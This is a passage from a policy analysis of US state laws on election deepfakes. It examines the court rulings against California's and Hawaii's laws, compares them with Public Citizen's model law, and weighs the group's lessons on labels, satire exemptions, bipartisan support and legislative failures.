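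Both judges heard conflicting expert evidence on the first point. The states' evidence was that deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for a correction to catch up. The Hawaii plaintiffs' expert replied that written falsehoods are the same, and that crowd-sourced fact-checking reduces their spread. In California, the plaintiffs pointed to Community Notes, the system that lets X users attach corrections to posts. Minnesota also offered experts who doubted that more speech would be enough, but the court excluded the statement of one, Jeff Hancock, because it cited a journal article that ChatGPT had invented.

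The states had to prove that the alternatives would fail, and neither judge thought they had. But fact-checks that slow a rumour over several weeks may do little about the case that worries Public Citizen most, a fake released days or hours before the vote. Even the 1927 Supreme Court opinion that Mendez quoted in support of more speech recommends it only "if there be time" to expose the falsehood. This qualification helps Weissman's argument only for the last days of a campaign, because a candidate with two months to go has time to reply.

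His claim about labels has mixed support. Mendez supported it in 2024 when he said a narrow labelling rule might survive. AB 2839 was a poor test of it because the law banned most labelled deepfakes too. Hawaii's law, which was a better test, failed in court.

Weissman was partly right about the satire label and the font size. They were the main reasons for one part of the 2024 ruling, but Mendez had already found the basic ban too broad. In 2025 the state asked him to delete the font-size rule and keep the satire label. He refused because the law would still have required labels on jokes but not on more harmful fakes.

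### Would the model law do better?

Comparing the texts shows how much of Mendez's criticism applies to Public Citizen's own draft.

| | AB 2839 (2024) | AB 502 (2026) | Model law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deepfake with an AI label | Still banned | Still banned | Allowed |
| Satire | Needs a label | Needs a label only if a reasonable person might miss the joke | Needs no label |
| Size of label on video | At least as large as the largest other text | At least 4 percent of the height or width | Easily readable |
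| Period for candidate deepfakes | 120 days before the election | 30 days before | 90 days before |
| Who may sue | Any recipient, as well as candidates and officials | The person depicted, candidates and committees in the race, election officials | The candidate depicted |
| Distributor's state of mind | Knowledge and malice | Knowledge and malice | Knew or should have known |

The model law avoids the objections about satire labels, oversized text and lawsuits by strangers. Public Citizen has dropped its earlier rule on text size, although it is unclear whether the ruling was the reason. The model law also doesn't require predicting a fake's effect on a candidate's "electoral prospects", because its test is the maker's intent. It exempts satire but doesn't define it, which still leaves humorists some uncertainty.

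The model law's standard for the distributor's state of mind is more open to challenge than AB 2839's. California punished only people who knew the content was false or recklessly disregarded the truth, and Mendez still found that the law reached protected speech. Public Citizen's "should have known" standard covers more people. The model law's definition of a deepfake requires an intent to injure a candidate or party or to deceive voters, but Mendez held that a false statement does not lose constitutional protection even if the speaker intends to deceive.

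That holding also weakens Public Citizen's claim that regulating deepfakes is a way of regulating fraud. The model law doesn't require that anyone relied on the lie or suffered an injury, and Mendez explained that fraud requires both.

Whether the model law discriminates by viewpoint is a closer question. The words "or otherwise deceive a voter" could cover a fake that flatters a candidate, so the model law is more even-handed than AB 2839. But the only private person who may sue is the candidate depicted, who has no reason to sue over a flattering fake. Park made a similar point about Hawaii's law, which looked neutral but was likely to work mainly against critics. An election agency could correct the imbalance by fining the makers of flattering fakes too.

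The model law would face strict scrutiny because it applies only to content about candidates and parties, compels a label and has special rules for broadcasters and news publishers. A state could argue that it is milder than Act 191 because it has no criminal penalties, covers a shorter period, requires a smaller label and exempts satire. But those differences would not address Park's main reason for striking down Act 191, and the state would still have to prove that fact-checking, voter education and existing laws were not enough. Park's and Mendez's rulings are trial-court decisions, so other judges are free to disagree with them. No appeals court in these cases has yet decided whether an election-deepfake law violates the First Amendment.

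## What did Public Citizen learn, and do its lessons hold up?

After 2024, Public Citizen advised legislators to define deepfakes clearly, require labels instead of banning content, and exempt satire. It also said that both parties support such laws and that most bills had failed only for lack of time. The drafting advice is mostly sound, although label requirements have proved more vulnerable in court than the group hoped. Its explanation for why bills failed is much weaker.

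Public Citizen's lessons are spread across its newsletter, slides, testimony and press statements. It does not appear to have published a separate report on them.

### The year-end reviews

In its January and February 2025 newsletter, Public Citizen (2025) said it had supplied model language, recruited legislators to introduce bills, testified, and worked with local organisations. It called the total of 20 states "remarkable" and acknowledged "less success" in Washington. The FEC had refused to act, and efforts at the Federal Communications Commission and in Congress had produced nothing before the election.

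The group described its own work but not what the laws had achieved. It did not mention that there were no known prosecutions, or that Robert Weissman had publicly criticised the October 2024 order against California's main new law.

A year later, Public Citizen (2026) moved the subject from the newsletter's democracy page to its page on technology companies. It wrote that more than half the states had made political deepfakes "illegal", which is an overstatement because most of the laws allow deepfakes that are labelled. It again left out enforcement, and it did not mention the August 2025 rulings against California. The Hawaii ruling probably came too late for that issue of the newsletter. Newsletters for supporters tend to be upbeat, but the group has not published a franker assessment elsewhere.

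### The drafting lessons

The closest thing to a post-election review is one slide in *A.I. Deepfakes And Chatbots*, which Ilana Beller presented to an Alaska Senate committee on 6 February 2025. Under the heading "Lessons Learned", she listed a clear definition, a depiction of something the person never said or did, intent to harm or deceive, an exemption for satire, and liability for the distributor. All of these are in the model law, which Public Citizen was circulating by January 2024, so the election seems to have confirmed the group's views more than it changed them.

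The slide includes no reasons, but Beller explained the model law's definition when the committee's chair asked how to tell a harmless edit from an illegal one. She said that removing a mole or adjusting someone's height would not meet it, according to the minutes (Alaska State Legislature, 2025).

That line can be hard to draw. In *Victory in Virginia!*, the free-speech group FIRE attacked a 2025 bill that covered any edit creating a "fundamentally different impression" of the original. FIRE argued that this could include cropping a photo to fit a page, if the crop removed another person or part of the background. Public Citizen's definition has a similar test, but its intent requirement would protect an innocent crop. That requirement may not protect the shop owner in FIRE's other example, who buys a newspaper ad criticising the mayor and uses a slightly edited, unflattering photo. She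 may well intend to hurt the mayor's reputation, so she would be protected only if a judge found the edit too small to matter.

Gardner and Cleland (2026) raise a different objection in *Protect Elections by Punishing Deception Narrowly, Not by Banning Technology*, arguing that AI is hard to define in a statute. Under a narrow definition, a liar can switch to another tool, while a broad one may cover ordinary photo editing or even autocomplete. Public Citizen's draft largely avoids this problem because it covers realistic but false content made with any digital technology. But the label it prescribes mentions only AI, so someone who used ordinary editing software to cut the word "not" from an interview would have to tell viewers, wrongly, that AI had done it.

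Shelley, who runs Public Citizen's Texas office, says in *Public Citizen Testimony in Support of SB 893* that the intent requirement is meant to punish only malicious people. Shelley also praises SB 893, a 2025 Texas bill, for moving intent from the definition of a deepfake to the offence. The model law has intent in the definition, so it might catch someone who reposts another person's malicious fake in good faith. Public Citizen could close that gap by making the same change to the model law.

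Events since 2024 strongly support the satire exemption, because satirists brought the lawsuits that defeated AB 2839 in California and Act 191 in Hawaii.

Rhode Island shows why it matters who is liable. A bill there passed the House in 2024 but died in a Senate committee. Secretary of State Gregg Amore attributes the delay to broadcasters and technology companies, which feared being sued for carrying unlabelled ads (Ocean State Media, *After Winning Over House for Second Year, Fate of Election Deepfakes Bill*, 2025). The 2025 version put the legal risk on candidates, campaigns and political action committees. It passed the House 64–1, and the state enacted a law that July.

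This supports Beller's point, though "distributor" is a poor word for it, since broadcasters and platforms distribute ads too. But Rhode Island's solution, a rule aimed at campaigns and committees, leaves out private individuals, while Beller's slides recommend covering everyone, including influencers.

### Labels instead of bans

Beller told the Alaska committee that a labelling rule was less likely than a ban to face a First Amendment challenge. Most states have chosen labels. In the Kansas Press Association's *As AI political deepfake advertisements go viral, state lawmakers struggle* (2026), a University of Denver scholar names only three exceptions as of June 2026: Maryland, Minnesota and Texas.

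The lawsuits so far roughly fit her prediction. Bans are rare, yet challengers sued over California's and Minnesota's. Hawaii's law allowed labelled deepfakes and still failed in court, so requiring labels instead of banning deepfakes lowers the legal risk but doesn't remove it.

At the same hearing, Beller gave the opposite advice about intimate deepfakes, which are fabricated sexual images of real people. She said a disclaimer should be no defence in those cases, because it does not undo the damage to the victim's reputation or mental health. The two positions are consistent if the aim of an election law is to stop voters being fooled. But the model law also covers fakes intended to injure a candidate's reputation, and a label may do little to prevent that harm.

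### Support from both parties

In the slides, Beller claims "strong bipartisan support" and unanimous votes. Public Citizen makes a similar claim in its tracker about every state that has passed a law, and the vote margins in several legislatures support it. In its February 2025 testimony for a South Dakota bill, Public Citizen (2025) added that the laws were "overwhelmingly popular", citing a poll in which 80 percent of voters were concerned about deepfakes of candidates. However, voters who are concerned about deepfakes may not support a particular law.

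Bipartisan votes did not stop governors from vetoing the bills. In June 2024 Louisiana's Republican governor, Jeff Landry, vetoed two. One would have banned deceptive deepfakes, with fines of up to $10,000 and up to two years in prison, according to Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest HB 154* (2024). The other, summarised in Louisiana Legislature's *Résumé Digest SB 97* (2024), would have required disclosure. It had passed the Senate 37–0 and the House 78–21, according to LegiScan's *LA SB97* (2024).

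Landry gave almost the same reasons for both vetoes: First Amendment concerns, unsettled law, and the need for the state to study the technology first. He was therefore no more receptive to the milder approach that Public Citizen recommends. That approach did better two years later, when Louisiana enacted a law requiring AI warnings on certain campaign ads and calls.

Virginia's legislature was more divided. The 2025 bill that FIRE opposed required a label on campaign ads containing altered or AI-made material. As introduced, it carried a civil penalty of up to $25,000 and made wilful violations a crime, according to VPAP's *HB2479* (2025). It passed the House 76–22 but the Senate only 23–17 (LegiPlex, 2025). Governor Glenn Youngkin, also a Republican, vetoed it on 24 March, and the House upheld the veto.

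FIRE had lobbied for that veto. The R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets and limited government, had also lobbied for it in a letter by McIsaac, *R Street Institute's Opposition to Virginia House Bill 2479*. FIRE argued that a compulsory label can mislead voters by making an accurate ad look false because someone used AI to produce it. Public Citizen's draft is less exposed to this objection because it requires labels only on content that is realistic but false.

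### Did the bills run out of time?

According to Beller's slides, most of the failed bills failed "because of time". This is plausible, since many state legislatures meet for only a few months a year. The tracker shows 13 states in which a bill passed one chamber in 2024 and then died, leaving the state without a law that year.

By November 2026, only four of those states had acted: Kentucky, Maryland, Rhode Island and South Dakota. Alaska, Connecticut, Georgia, Iowa, Missouri, North Carolina, Oklahoma, West Virginia and Wyoming had not. Most of the thirteen would probably have acted by then if lack of time had been the main obstacle. A legislature can run out of time year after year, but its leaders choose which bills get a vote. Rhode Island's 2024 bill expired with the session, but Amore attributed its failure to opposition from broadcasters and technology companies.

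Louisiana's vetoes had nothing to do with the calendar. Virginia's veto came after Beller's presentation, so she could not have taken it into account. Another Virginia bill passed both chambers in 2026 but failed in March. The tracker does not list a reason.

The best evidence against the claim comes from Alaska and Massachusetts. Alaska's Senate Bill 64 passed the Senate in 2025 and the House in 2026, but legislators removed its election-deepfake provision. Curi and Deehan (2026) report in *As states ban political deepfakes, Mass. lawmakers lag behind* that the Massachusetts House passed two deepfake bills almost unanimously in February 2026, and that both then sat in the Senate. Legislators later put deepfake rules into a larger bill, which passed both chambers only after they had removed those rules. The tracker gives no reason for either removal. Someone may have objected, or sponsors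 may have dropped a disputed part to save the rest, but both legislatures had time to pass the remainder of each bill.

Massachusetts also had a local example, since a Republican candidate for governor had used an AI copy of Governor Maura Healey's voice in an Instagram ad. In Rhode Island, Senator Lou DiPalma had predicted the opposite reaction to a local case: "Once something happens in a local election, watch how fast this passes."

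The group was also too hopeful about 2025. In Public Citizen's *In New Legislative Sessions, State Legislators Push for Bipartisan AI Regulations* (2025), Beller said that "no momentum is being lost" and hoped that all or nearly all states would have laws by the end of the year. By a count from the tracker, 16 states passed their first election-deepfake law in 2024, seven in 2025 and five in 2026. Some slowdown was inevitable as fewer states remained, but 17 have never passed such a law.

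### The threat from Washington

Public Citizen's other political lesson was that federal preemption could undo its work in the states. In May 2025 a House committee took up a proposal to stop states from enforcing AI laws for ten years. Duffy reports in *US Senate Votes To Strike Controversial AI Regulation Moratorium* that it would have covered laws on political deepfakes. The Senate later voted 99 to 1 to remove a version of the proposal from a budget bill.

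Public Citizen credits that result partly to the coalition of more than 500 organisations it led and to its 50-state analysis of the laws at risk. Both may have helped, but such a lopsided vote suggests that opposition extended well beyond one coalition.

Public Citizen supported federal rules that states could exceed. In a 2025 statement to a Senate subcommittee, it asked Congress to set a national minimum, including clear labels on AI-generated content. That December, President Trump signed an executive order that the group described as a threat to state AI laws. When its count reached 30 states in May 2026, Public Citizen again urged Congress to leave the states' authority alone.

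The concern is reasonable, but so far the states have lost deepfake laws to court rulings, not to any new federal law.

### Did the advice change after the court losses?

Beller's February 2025 testimony for Public Citizen in South Dakota described the danger of deepfakes, listed examples from several countries and stressed support from both parties. It made no First Amendment argument. Beller dated one of the examples, the fake Slovak recording, to 2024, but Slovakia's election took place in September 2023.

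Public Citizen's emphasis was different in its testimony to Maine legislators, a letter from Craig Holman. It opened with free speech, explaining that the bill would not prohibit deepfakes and would cover only those meant to harm or deceive. The bill would also exclude minor edits, satire and legitimate news coverage. The letter is dated January 2025, apparently a mistake for January 2026, when the legislature filed it.

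This may not be a response to the California rulings, which Holman's letter does not mention. Beller had recommended labels on First Amendment grounds in Alaska before the final California ruling, and the two letters had different authors. Parts of Holman's letter also look old, such as its description of deepfakes as legal in "most states", which was no longer true by 2026. The Hawaii ruling, which went against a labelling law, came only at the end of that January. The group seems to have put more stress on free speech without changing what it recommended.

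Shelley's Texas testimony shows the group is flexible about its own model law. The bill kept criminal penalties, which the model law lacks. It made creating and distributing a deceptive video a Class A misdemeanour and added a lesser offence for still images. It also made a clear label a defence for images, which would have brought Texas closer to the disclosure approach.

Shelley also supported removing the rule that limited the Texas law to the 30 days before an election. Shelley called the limit "arbitrary" and argued that requiring malicious intent made timing irrelevant. Yet Public Citizen's model law has a 90-day window, and Beller listed a time limit among the usual elements of such laws. The change would have avoided the dispute over dates in Vikki Goodwin's complaint, but it would have restricted speech all year. California, by contrast, shortened its window to 30 days after losing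 in court. The Texas bill failed in June 2025.

### How much did deepfakes matter in 2024?

All of this advice assumes that election deepfakes are dangerous enough to need special laws. The R Street Institute questioned that after the election. It agreed that people had used AI to spread falsehoods but saw no widespread disruption, and it offered three reasons:

- News coverage, public warnings and technology companies' precautions had prepared voters.
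- Fakes of famous people were still easy to detect and rebut.
- Donald Trump's clear victory and Kamala Harris's quick concession left little room for false claims about the count.

R Street urged legislators to reconsider whether the new state laws were necessary and effective. The research that Tuquero reported points the same way.

But R Street's own reasons make 2024 a poor guide to later elections. The next election may be close, and R Street expected the technology to improve. Few people check a fake of a little-known candidate, so R Street's point about detection is also weakest in state and local races, where Public Citizen's campaign matters most.

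Public Citizen argues that the average deepfake does not matter, because "you only need one bad elections deepfake," according to Beller's slides. A quiet year does not refute this, but the risk of a rare disaster could justify the laws only if they would make such a disaster less likely. They may not, because the person most likely to release a fake two days before a vote is also unlikely to label it, and a court may need more than two days to have it taken down.

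The Brennan Center, a law and policy institute at New York University, also treats 2024 as a warning. It wants safeguards in place before more advanced AI can cause "irreversible havoc" in elections. Its researchers tested popular chatbots between February and August 2026, and again in October. Ahmed (2026) reports in *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* that the chatbots consistently challenged election conspiracy theories, but most could not recognise AI-generated images, audio or video, even their own. A voter who asks a chatbot whether a clip is real may therefore get no useful answer, though the tests don't show that trained investigators would miss the same fakes.

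Public Citizen's model law does not cover some of the growing dangers. In *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, Larry Norden, who heads the Brennan Center's elections work, told Hendrix (2026) that officials increasingly face threats of violence because of election misinformation, some of it connected with AI. Gardner and Cleland write that officials now worry less about fake candidate ads than about fake evidence of fraud. They cite a report by Los Angeles County's registrar that people had used AI to manipulate footage of ballot counting during California's June 2026 primary. The model law would not cover such a video unless it also depicted a candidate or party.
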